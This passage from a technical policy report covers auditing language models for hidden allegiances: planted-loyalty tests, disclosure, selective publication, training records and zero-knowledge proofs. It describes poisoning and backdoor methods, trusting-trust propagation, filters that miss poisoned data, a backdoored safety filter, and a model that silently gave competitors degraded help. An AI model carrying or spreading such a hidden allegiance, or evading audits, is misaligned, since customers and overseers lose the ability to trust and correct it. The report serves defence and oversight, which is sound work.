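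The auditors also need clean copies mixed in with the disloyal ones. The clean copies should have had a similar amount of harmless extra training, or the auditors might just learn to recognise altered models. Neither the auditors nor the developer should know which copies are disloyal, or how many. The planting firm can publish a fingerprint of the answer key before the audits start, so that nobody can secretly change the key afterwards.

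The organisers also have to set the scoring rule in advance. Flagging a model as suspicious is easier than naming its principal, and an auditor who picks a name at random from a list of 25 will be right 4% of the time. The final report should cover every auditor and every model, and give both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, since an auditor who flags every model has a perfect detection rate.

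Twenty disloyal copies are too few to measure the detection rate precisely. If the auditors catch 12, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, and after a later clean result, a customer would put the chance that the model is disloyal somewhere between 0.4% and 1.3%. Measuring false alarms takes even more copies. A team that clears all of 20 clean copies might still flag up to 14% of clean models, and it would have to clear all of about 300 to show that its false-alarm rate is below 1%.

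The main weakness of such a test is that planted loyalties may be easier to find than real ones. The planting firm has a deadline and a fee, while an intelligence service may have years and can try its model against every published audit method before using it. Detection also depends on how the loyalty was instilled. Lamerton and Roger's automated auditor exposed some planted loyalties far more often than others. If a team's detection rate fell from 60% to 20% against a real attacker, a clean result would leave a 1.6% probability of a hidden loyalty, about twice the figure implied by the test.

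Organisers can narrow this gap by paying the planting firm extra for each loyalty the auditors miss, and by quoting the detection rate for the hardest kind of loyalty instead of the average. Test results can also understate how well auditors would detect a real loyalty, because a stranger who poisons public web pages has less control than a firm working on the model directly and may produce something cruder. But nobody has a list of real hidden allegiances to check against, so any estimate of the gap relies on judgement.

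### What developers disclose

Developers publish most of their results in system cards, long technical reports that accompany a new model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broader set of evaluations and its work with a range of outside testers. A broad set of tests is useful, but it may not include one for hidden allegiance, and its breadth does not show how often the tests would detect such an allegiance.

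Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The card's table of contents lists tests of political even-handedness, social bias and election integrity, but in more than 200 pages no heading mentions loyalty to a named person, company or government. Anthropic also reports that its monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running deception. Here too, the value of finding nothing depends on how often the monitoring catches such behavior, and that rate may be falling. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at completing side tasks undetected, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

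The closest published test to a loyalty test measures whether Claude favours Claude. Evaluators have the model grade transcripts and check whether the grade rises when they say that Claude wrote them. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of an earlier system card, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 added less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. The same method would work for testing loyalty to people. Evaluators could attribute a proposal to Anthropic's chief executive in half the runs and to a rival's in the other half. An outsider should choose the names, including those of the developer's own leaders, and run the test, because employees may be reluctant to produce evidence against their boss. Finding an allegiance may take little effort if it isn't hidden. Simon Willison, for example, saw Grok 4 look up Elon Musk's opinions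 after asking it one question.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic based part of its argument that sabotage was unlikely on prior expectations, including experience with earlier models and the incentives that training creates. These are sensible reasons to doubt that a model became disloyal by accident, but they offer much less reassurance about an insider who deliberately changes what training rewards.

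Readers can also take a result to cover more than it does. In a revised version of its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic clarified that its red team had tested only one key component of a system for monitoring training. The full system might do better than that component if other parts catch what it misses, or worse if many bad examples never reach the component. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the correction, but anyone who relied on the first version misunderstood what the red team had tested.

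In June 2026 Anthropic's original *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 disclosed limits on how well the model would help develop frontier language models, for example by building pre-training pipelines. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but unlike the company's safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, these limits "will not be visible to the user". According to the blog post *Fable 5's Silent Sabotage* (2026), a backlash forced the company to reverse the policy within 48 hours. The changelog in the revised *System Card* (2026), dated two days after the release, describes the passage as an account of the "initial version" of these safeguards.

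Anthropic had announced this, so it was not a hidden allegiance. Without that announcement, a model that quietly gave its maker's competitors worse help would have come very close to meeting the definition. An outside red team could have found the behavior only by comparing the quality of answers on that kind of work, and a team without a specific suspicion would have had little reason to do so.

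### Rivals as red teams

A competitor makes an attractive red team because it has a strong motive to find faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and both relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 through the public interface in four areas: conflicting instructions, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's rules), false statements and scheming. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation and support for misuse, among other things.

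The exchange produced some unflattering results. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in OpenAI's tests for false statements. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with harmful requests more readily than comparable Claude models, according to a summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. No model showed egregious misalignment. Anthropic believes no single team can explore every useful test, VentureBeat reported, and OpenAI valued seeing its models in scenarios it had not thought to prioritise.

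Neither company listed loyalty to a named principal among its subjects, but one of OpenAI's tests is relevant. The testers put a password in the model's instructions, told the model to keep it secret, and tried to extract it. Both Claude models scored perfectly. This helps businesses that want to keep their instructions private, but it also means that models in 2025 could already withstand a good deal of questioning about something they had been told to hide. A loyalty acquired in training may be easier or harder to draw out than a password in a prompt.

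Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access soon afterwards in a dispute over its terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had come close to a further agreement. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, it would have been legally binding and would have given each company interface access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones. Each company would also have promised not to keep the other's data. Customers would therefore already have had access to a disloyal model before the rival could test it, and the tester might have struggled to support a disputed finding later without that data.

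Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal reached the contract stage and then fell through for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests several obstacles. A tester learns where its competitor's model is weak, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. Elon Musk, who proposed a similar scheme, pointed out that a company that released a model after a rival's warning would face "enormous" liability. A company that arranges no tests receives no warnings, so the first to volunteer takes on a legal risk that the others avoid. Ehsan thinks a rule that applied to every company would remove that difference, but warns that two dominant companies could certify each other without making anyone much safer.

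OpenAI said in mid-September 2026 that it was working on safety steps with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, Claims Journal, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were also expanding their work with outside evaluators, although *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. Rivals are usefully independent in that neither wants to flatter the other, but a Chinese ministry that suspects Washington would gain little assurance from one American company vouching for another.

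### Results that stay in the drawer

All these calculations assume that outsiders see every result. Suppose a developer commissions five independent audits, each with a 60% chance of catching a disloyal model, and publishes only one that the model passed. A disloyal model has a 40% chance of passing any one audit but a 92% chance of passing at least one of the five. A reader who thinks the published audit was the only one would lower their estimate of the probability that the model is disloyal from 2% to 0.8%, when it should fall only to about 1.8%.

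Stopping early has a similar effect. A model that favours its principal in one test out of 1,000 has a 74% chance of getting through 300 tests without doing so, but only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000. A developer that doesn't want to find anything can stop at 300 and report a clean run. The effect of redactions is harder to measure. METR found that examples Anthropic had withheld from the public made the company's monitoring look weaker, but outsiders usually can't tell whether missing material would help or hurt the developer's case.

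Medicine's standard remedy for selective publication is advance registration, which leading journals have required of clinical trials since 2005. Before testing begins, the developer would deposit a plan with an outside body, stating which model it will test, which principals it will check for hidden allegiance to, how many tests it will run and how it will score them. Anyone could then see if a planned audit was never published or was cut short. The plan can stay secret until the tests are over if the developer publishes a cryptographic hash of it at the start.

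Registration doesn't catch a developer that runs trial audits privately and registers only the ones it expects to pass. To help detect this, an outside custodian could keep a sealed log of every test run and open it for a regulator or in a dispute. The log would need to record runs automatically, and each entry would need to include a fingerprint of the previous one so that deletions can be detected. Even so, an executive with a spare copy of the model could test it on a machine that the log doesn't cover.

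Outside reviewers can do part of the checking from published documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Such comparisons can reveal that a test in one release's card is missing from the next. Developers can also publish criticism alongside their own conclusions. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review and one by METR. If a report is redacted, an auditor who has read the full text should sign a statement on whether the cuts change its conclusions.

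A bounty pays strangers for finding a hidden allegiance, and if an independent judge receives the claims, the developer can't choose which of them to hear from. If nobody claims the bounty, outsiders still don't know how likely the searchers were to find an allegiance that existed. The organisers could estimate this by including some models with planted allegiances and paying for finding those too. They would also need to require reproducible evidence, because models often produce false confessions of loyalty.

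Employees may be the only people who know about an audit missing from the log. Whistleblower protections should therefore cover anyone who reports a suppressed result, and confidentiality agreements should not stop them from taking it to a regulator. Laws that protect only reports of catastrophic risk may not be enough, since they are unlikely to cover a report that a model favours one supplier in price comparisons.

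### What developers should be allowed to withhold

Developers have good reasons to keep some details back. Publishing the exact tests would let attackers prepare for them, and instructions for planting a loyalty would help people who want to plant one. Test transcripts may also contain customers' data or directions for making a weapon. A developer can still publish how many audits it ran, how many it stopped, how often the auditors found planted loyalties, and how often they raised false alarms. It can also release old tests once it has replaced them.

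It is hardest to decide whether to publish the detection rate for each kind of loyalty. Customers need these rates to judge whether an audit covers the danger they care about, but an attacker could use them to learn which kind the auditors usually miss. One compromise would be to give all the rates to a regulator and publish only the lowest, without identifying the kind of loyalty.

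## Training records: showing how the model was made

A developer can try to show that nothing in the training process could have given the model a hidden allegiance, in addition to having a red team search the finished model for one. If the developer records the data, the code, the grading of answers and the changes to the weights, and outsiders can check these records, an attacker has to leave evidence or corrupt the people who keep the records. The records would be especially useful against a loyalty that only a password activates, because tests have almost no chance of activating it.

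The developer has to make the records during training, in a form that nobody can alter undetected, because outsiders can't check them later by training the model again. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) points out that the same code and data can produce different weights on a second run, and that retraining a large model would cost too much.

### What to record at each step

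Banerjee and Aarne recommend most of these records:

| Step | What the developer records | What the record could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The source, date and fingerprint of each document, and the supplier of any purchased data | Documents from a source that an attacker controlled |
| Filtering | The filter program, and every change it made to the data | A weakened filter, or data that someone added after filtering |
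| Pre-training | The starting weights, the settings, the order of the data and regular snapshots of the weights | A sudden change that the recorded data cannot explain |
| Post-training | Every example and grading rule, with its author or the model that wrote it | Examples that reward the model for favouring someone |
| Release | The final weights, the test results and the names of those who approved them | A different model that someone swapped in after the audits |

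The developer can test the filter by planting documents that it should catch. If they get through, someone may have tampered with the filter.

Pre-training is the hardest step to record because the weights change constantly. Ideally, the developer would save a snapshot after every change, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this to require more storage than is available. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, 100,000 snapshots would fill 200,000 terabytes, but keeping only every thousandth snapshot would take 200 terabytes.

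Post-training probably needs the closest monitoring. Most of its data is private, so an attacker usually needs inside access, but an insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also think developers probably vet this data less strictly than text from the internet.

### Hashes, Merkle trees and logs

A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns any file into 64 characters. The hash of the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a developer that publishes a file's hash cannot substitute another file later.

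The hash of a predictable file can still reveal its contents. Someone who guessed that the file contained only "hello" could hash that word and compare the two hashes. To prevent this, the developer adds a secret random number to the file before hashing it, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains, and reveals the number when it reveals the file.

A Merkle tree commits a developer to a whole collection of documents with a single hash. With four documents, A, B, C and D, it works like this:

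1. The developer hashes each document, which gives a, b, c and d.
2. It joins a to b and hashes the pair to get ab, then does the same with c and d to get cd.
3. It joins ab to cd, hashes them to get the "root", and publishes the root.

If an auditor later asks for document C, the developer hands over C together with d and ab. The auditor hashes C to get c, combines it with d to get cd, combines that with ab, and compares the result with the published root. If the developer had changed one letter of C, the results would not match. The auditor does not need to see A, B or D. In a collection of a billion documents, the developer has to supply only 30 hashes with each document, less than a kilobyte. It can also hash each document together with a note of its source, so that it cannot later change its account of where the document came from.

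If each entry in a log contains the hash of the previous one, anyone who alters an old entry has to recalculate all the later hashes. An executive who controls the whole log could do that, unless the developer regularly sends the latest hash to someone outside the company. *OVIG* (2026) proposes a method for checking training that one company carries out for another. Before the work starts, the model's owner publishes root hashes that commit it to a specific starting model and dataset. These hashes go on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to rewrite.

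Hashes show that nobody has changed a record since the developer committed to it, but the record may have been false from the start. A developer could commit to clean data and then train on something else. To prevent this, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes that the developer also prove that training followed the record. Aguirre and Millet used a security chip to sign a record that ties data and code to the resulting weights. Their prototype covered only further training of an existing model, and it could not detect poisoned data.

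### Controls that bind executives

Banerjee and Aarne want several people to approve any change to the data, the filters or the released model. If an attacker has a 5% chance of corrupting or deceiving each of three approvers, and they act independently, the chance of getting past all three is about one in 8,000. But if the attacker is a chief executive who can dismiss all three, they are not independent and the calculation means very little. Senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews.

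Kwon and colleagues recommend "zero-trust" access to the training systems, under which executives go through the same checks as everyone else. But if the company's own staff run those checks, an outsider still has to trust them. The checks would be stronger if one of the required approvals had to come from someone the company cannot dismiss, such as an auditor appointed by a regulator. Changes to the software that enforces the approvals would need the same outside approval, or an administrator could switch the software off.

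These controls slow down research, and Banerjee and Aarne expect the lost productivity to put companies off.

### How many documents an auditor has to read

Once a developer has committed to its data, an auditor can choose documents at random and ask to see them. Suppose k of the N documents are bad and the auditor picks n. The chance of missing every bad one is about (1 − n/N)^k. For a 90% chance of picking at least one, the auditor needs

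n ≈ N(1 − 0.1^(1/k))

A reasonable value for k is 250, based on an experiment by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. One hundred documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

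| Data | Bad documents | Sample for a 90% chance of picking one |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data, one billion documents | 250 | 9.2 million |
| The same data | 10,000 | 230,000 |
| The riskiest 1% of it, if all the bad documents are there | 250 | 92,000 |
| Post-training data, one million examples | 250 | 9,200 |

One person reading a document a minute would need about 77 working years to read 9.2 million documents, so a language model would have to do most of the reading. The post-training sample would take a person about four weeks. Records of where documents came from also greatly reduce the work by letting the auditor concentrate on risky sources, such as new code repositories that anyone can edit.

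Instilling a hidden allegiance probably takes more than 250 documents. Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. Lamerton and Roger compared a simple backdoor with loyalty to a politician in the same model. The backdoor worked every time after about 900 examples, while the loyalty needed about 60,000 conversations to work about 70% of the time. They were altering a finished model, so the numbers may not apply to pre-training, but they suggest that an auditor who plans for 250 bad documents is being cautious.

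A sample of 9.2 million documents would contain, on average, only two or three of the 250 bad ones. If the developer could withhold a few documents, perhaps because they contained personal data, it could withhold exactly those. The auditor therefore has to treat every refusal as a failure, or have someone both sides trust review the withheld documents.

### Recognising a bad document

The formula also holds only if the auditor recognises every bad document they read. An auditor who recognises one in ten needs a sample ten times as large, and reading the entire collection won't help an auditor who recognises none.

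Lamerton and Roger tested how well a language model could do this. They mixed their poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, drew 100 at random from each mixture, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was on a scale from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the mixture was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned (71%). At 6.25% it was three of five (60%), and at 3.125% it was one of three (33%). These counts are so small that the true rate for the last mixture could be anywhere from 1% to 91%.

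Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable for a small post-training set but much less reasonable for text from the internet. In each mixture, the monitor also gave its top rating to two clean conversations, about 2% of the clean ones. At that rate, a sample of 9.2 million documents would yield more than 180,000 false alarms and, at best, two or three correct flags.

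Filtering the data before training has a similar problem. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents. An attacker who needs 250 to get through would have to plant 250,000. For a future model trained on 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), those documents would still make up only about 0.0003% of the text.

### Data that looks innocent

Some poisoned data contains nothing that a reader would recognise as bad. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues had a model that favoured a certain animal write sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes came to favour the same animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, think this effect is fragile. In their experiments with open models, it depended on LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small add-on to the weights, and it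 disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also weakened when the system prompt differed from the one used in training.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a sturdier version that also passed between unrelated families of models. The poisoned data consisted of short, ordinary answers to everyday questions, written by a model that favoured a target such as the United Kingdom. The researchers tried 11 defences applied to the data, and none reliably stopped the preference from spreading. Their main filters flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the filtering model was told the target and how the attack worked. When another model rewrote every answer before training, GPT-4.1 still named the United Kingdom as its favourite 44% of the time.

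Naming a favourite country is very different from secretly working for it. The attack's success also depended on the share of the data that was poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found. A stranger who plants a few hundred web pages would therefore probably fail, but an insider who supplies much of a post-training set might succeed. An auditor who sampled that set would draw many poisoned examples but recognise almost none of them as poisoned.

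Questioning the finished models worked better than filtering. A judge model flagged that "something is off" in every test of the simple version and in 30% of tests of a clean model, but this worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Records of the instructions given to the model that wrote the answers could also help. The answers looked harmless but the instructions were not, so an auditor who could see the instructions would have caught the attack. Publishing the data alone would not be enough. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) concludes that poisoned data is generally hard to find even when the whole training set is open, and warns that attackers can study open data for weaknesses.

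### Models that help to make their successors

If the model that wrote the examples was already disloyal, its instructions may look innocent as well. Ken Thompson described a similar problem in a 1984 lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". His example was the compiler, the program that turns source code into the form that a computer runs. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (2025) sets out the attack:

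1. An attacker adds two hidden functions to a compiler. One recognises the login program and gives it a secret password. The other recognises the compiler's own source code and adds both functions to the new copy.
2. The attacker installs this compiler and deletes the hidden functions from its source code.
3. Whenever someone uses it to compile the clean source code, the new compiler contains both functions again.

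Anyone who reads the source code will find nothing wrong with it. Other tools can carry the same attack. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) demonstrates it with a small utility that runs after the compiler.

AI developers use existing models to write training code, generate and label examples, and filter data. A model with a hidden allegiance could pass it on through any of these jobs. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) examines this risk in three experimental coding agents that write new versions of themselves. Models used for monitoring are vulnerable too. Kwon and colleagues cite a study in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a safety filter, and the filter's quality fell so little that a red team could miss the backdoor.

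The records for a new model have to list every model that helped to make it, and an auditor needs the records of those models as well. Eventually the auditor will reach models for which nobody kept complete records. A developer that began keeping perfect records today would still be relying on code and data from older models. It could only test those models and hope the tests were good enough.

In 2005, David Wheeler published a way to check a compiler for hidden tampering. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the resulting program to compile the same source code again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. If they match, an attacker could have hidden tampering only by corrupting both compilers. This doesn't work for language models, because training with a different teacher model produces a different student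 model even when neither teacher is corrupted. A developer could still have another company's model label some of the same data and investigate the disagreements. That might expose labels slanted towards a principal, but it would miss a trait hidden in innocent-looking text.

### What the developer's defences prove to outsiders

Banerjee and Aarne describe four defences against hidden allegiances: securing the systems that build the model, auditing the data, auditing the finished model, and controlling what the model can do in use. They designed these mainly to keep attackers out, so even a defence that works well can give a suspicious customer little evidence that the model has no hidden allegiance.

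Security is the hardest to judge from outside. Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to keep their data filters secret and to split knowledge of them between teams, because an attacker who understands a filter can write around it. This secrecy also prevents customers from judging how good the filter is. A developer could publish a hash of the filter program and let an auditor inspect the program in confidence. The hash would at least prevent the developer from showing the auditor a better filter than the one it used.

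Data audits can give outsiders good evidence that a model's training data was not crudely poisoned, particularly in post-training. They also make audits of the model more useful. An auditor who learns that someone added 5,000 examples about one company knows to test the model for allegiance to that company.

Control means assuming that the model may be disloyal and limiting the damage through monitoring, narrow tasks and isolation. It provides no evidence that a model is loyal, but a customer can do much of it without the developer's help, for example by having a second company's model check the first model's code. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy from several developers for this reason.

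Forethought's research plan, a self-described rough note from January 2026, describes three levels of protection. Under Plan C, a company only audits its finished model. Plan B adds measures to stop anyone from replacing the audited model with another, and Plan A also tracks all the training data in a tamper-proof way. The author suspected that frontier companies were still at Plan C, where an attacker can skip the training data and swap in a disloyal model. The author considered Plan B inadequate in the long run, but thought companies would more likely than not reach Plan A before poisoned training data could cause a catastrophe, because AI would speed up the engineering.

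If a developer carried out Plan A but kept all the hashes to itself, customers would still have to take its word for how the model was made. Publishing the hashes during training costs almost nothing and reveals no secrets, and the developer can decide later who may inspect the documents behind them. The developer has to start publishing before anyone accuses it, because a hash published afterwards cannot show that the developer didn't rewrite the record first.

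## Zero-knowledge proofs: what could be proved without revealing the model

A developer that has published hashes of its data and weights still has to disclose the files before anyone can check their contents. A zero-knowledge proof would let it convince a verifier that a particular statement about the files is true without disclosing them.

The idea dates from the 1980s, and a common illustration uses two balls. Anna has a red ball and a green one, identical in every other way. She wants to convince her colour-blind friend Ben that the colours differ, without telling him which ball is red. Ben holds the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks Anna whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. The exchange has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

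- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier. Anna can see the colours, so she is right every time.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover almost always fails. If the balls were the same colour, Anna would have to guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times is about one in a million.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Ben already knew when he had swapped the balls, so he could have written down all the right answers himself. He still can't tell which ball is red.

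*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) requires the same properties of proofs about language models. In that paper, soundness means that a developer cannot swap in other weights or claim a score that the committed weights do not reach.

### How to check a model's arithmetic

A language model spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, and a verifier can check a multiplication without repeating it. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying table A by table B gives table C:

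A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), C = (19 22; 43 50)

The verifier picks a random pair of numbers, say (1, 10), and multiplies it by B and then by A, which gives (239, 543). Multiplying the pair by C gives the same result. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50 in C, the second number would have been 553, and the verifier would have caught the error. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, this check takes thousands of times less work than the full multiplication.

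A zero-knowledge system makes similar checks on committed numbers that the developer has masked with random ones. The developer can derive the random challenges from a hash of everything it has committed to so far, which makes it very hard to choose favorable ones. Anyone can then check the proof later without interacting with the developer.

The check needs exact arithmetic, but AI chips round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. With rounding to three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the chip adds from left to right, but to 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. An honest developer could therefore fail the check. Most proof systems avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers, which produces a slightly different model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a whole-number version of a 32-billion-weight model that picks the same next token as the original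 only 86% of the time. An audit of the original would not automatically apply to the version in the proof, so auditors should examine the whole-number version and the developer should serve that version to customers.

### Four statements that fit

| Statement a developer could prove | What it would rule out | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| This committed model gave this answer to this prompt | Another model answering in its place | An allegiance in the committed model |
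| The committed model got this score on a committed test | A false report of the score | Behaviour that the test does not bring out |
| These weights follow from the previous ones and this batch of data | An undeclared change in that step | Poison in the declared data or the starting weights |
| Every batch of data passed a stated filter | Data that the filter rejects | Poison that the filter misses |

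A developer could prove many other results in the same way. In ZkAudit, which Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues published in 2024, the developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can then request a calculation on the hidden data or weights, and the developer returns the result with a proof that it is correct. The researchers used ZkAudit for copyright and censorship audits of image classifiers and simple recommender systems, which were far smaller than today's language models.

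A regulator could use such a system to count the post-training examples that mention a certain company, without reading any of the data. But *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training do not hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because the verifier needs to know which procedure the proof is about.

### Why "no hidden allegiance" does not fit

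The argument has four premises:

1. A zero-knowledge proof about a model shows that a certain program, run on the committed files, gives a certain result.
2. Whether a model has a hidden allegiance depends partly on facts outside those files, namely whether someone installed the disposition on purpose and whether users were told.
3. Even without the question of intent, "this model favours nobody" is a claim about every possible input, and nobody knows a practical program that checks them all.
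4. Any program that judges whether an answer favours someone will make mistakes.

It follows that a developer can prove that its model passed a particular check, but not that the model has no hidden allegiance.

The first premise describes how these systems work. The second holds because two developers could end up with identical weights, one because an engineer planted a loyalty and the other by accident. A program that reads only the weights must return the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. Adding the training records to the committed files would help, but a record that an engineer approved an example does not show why the engineer approved it.

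An engineer who had the weights and knew the trigger could prove that a committed model favours someone, using a single pair of prompts and without revealing the trigger. Because of the third premise, nobody can prove in the same way that no such trigger exists, though better methods might one day overturn that premise.

Proofs can still be useful despite the fourth premise. The program could include a second model that judges the answers, and the proof would then show that this model had approved them, though its judgments could be wrong. Ordinary auditors also rely on fallible judges. The proof removes only the need to trust whoever reports the result.

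That would be very useful to an outsider who distrusts the auditors. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the auditor fixes a scoring rule, the developer commits to its weights, and only then does the auditor choose the test prompts, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. One score they suggest, as a fairness check, is the gap between a model's results on two sets of prompts. It would work equally well for a matched test in which only the name of the person who benefits changes. A Chinese ministry could write its own prompts about the 25 people on Banerjee's short list and know that the scores came from the committed American model, without relying on an American auditor. The scoring program could also apply a probe to the model's activations, which would give the ministry some of the benefits of white-box access.

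However, the developer sees the prompts, and the other limits of testing from outside still apply. Proving the results would also take time. Liang and colleagues measured 131 seconds for proving the main operations of a 13-billion-weight model on a text of 512 tokens. At that rate, proving the 110,000 runs needed to detect moderate favouritism towards 25 people would take one machine about five and a half months, or 100 machines less than two days.

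A proof that a developer filtered its training data can give no more assurance than the filter itself, and the main filters in the *Phantom Transfer* experiments missed almost all of the poisoned examples.

### What it costs to prove an answer

Proof systems have become much faster since 2024. That year, ZKML took about an hour to prove one answer from a version of GPT-2 with 81 million weights, and zkLLM took just over 13 minutes for a model with 13 billion. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting on AI verification, called real-time proofs for frontier models "increasingly plausible" in the coming years.

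Anthropic and outside cryptographers released a much larger system, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, and keeps the weights hidden. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that FlashProve would let users check that an answer came from the model the developer named, and not from one that a routing service or an attacker had substituted. It could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

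| System | What it proved | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML, 2024 | One answer, 81 million weights | About 1 hour on 128 virtual processors | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | One answer, 13 billion weights | 13 minutes on one GPU | Yes |
| Sable, November 2026 | A text of 4,096 tokens, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds on one GPU | No |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens, 400 billion weights | About 4 minutes on one GPU | Yes |

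GPUs are the chips that run most large models. The times aren't strictly comparable because the hardware differs and FlashProve's model uses only 16 billion of its weights for each token.

FlashProve still needs a lot of computing power. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts it at 71 to 93 times the chip time an ordinary server needs to read the same text. By default, each proof checks only the next token to which the model assigns the highest probability. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard.

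Sable covers whole replies, including any random choices the model makes, and takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself. Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. But each proof leaks a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes milliseconds where zkLLM takes 388 seconds on a 7-billion-weight model, but it also reveals some of the model's weights in every proof.

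A developer could save money by proving only a random 1% of its answers, provided it commits to every answer before the sample is drawn. At FlashProve's overhead, this would take roughly 70% to 95% more computing power than serving the answers alone. A single answer from a substituted model would have a 99% chance of going unchecked, but a developer that made 300 substitutions would have only a 5% chance of avoiding every check. Sampling therefore protects well against routine substitution but very poorly against a model that serves its principal on only one important day.

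Song's system checks the ordinary, rounded calculation at random places and allows for rounding errors, so it doesn't need the whole-number model. It also commits the developer to its hidden system prompt, so the developer could not secretly give one ministry different instructions. But at the default settings, a developer can break the token-choice rule for just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering this limit to a tenth takes 6.6 times as many samples. Even that would not assure a customer that a purchasing assistant is impartial, because changing the name of the recommended supplier may take only two or three tokens. Song says the system is not meant to catch such small changes.

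### From answers to training

Proving a training step is harder, because the proof must also cover how the step changed the weights. Liang and colleagues report that one system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes for each step of training a fairly small image classifier. VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds for one step of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to a 13-billion-weight model. Proving a million such steps one after another would take almost eight years.

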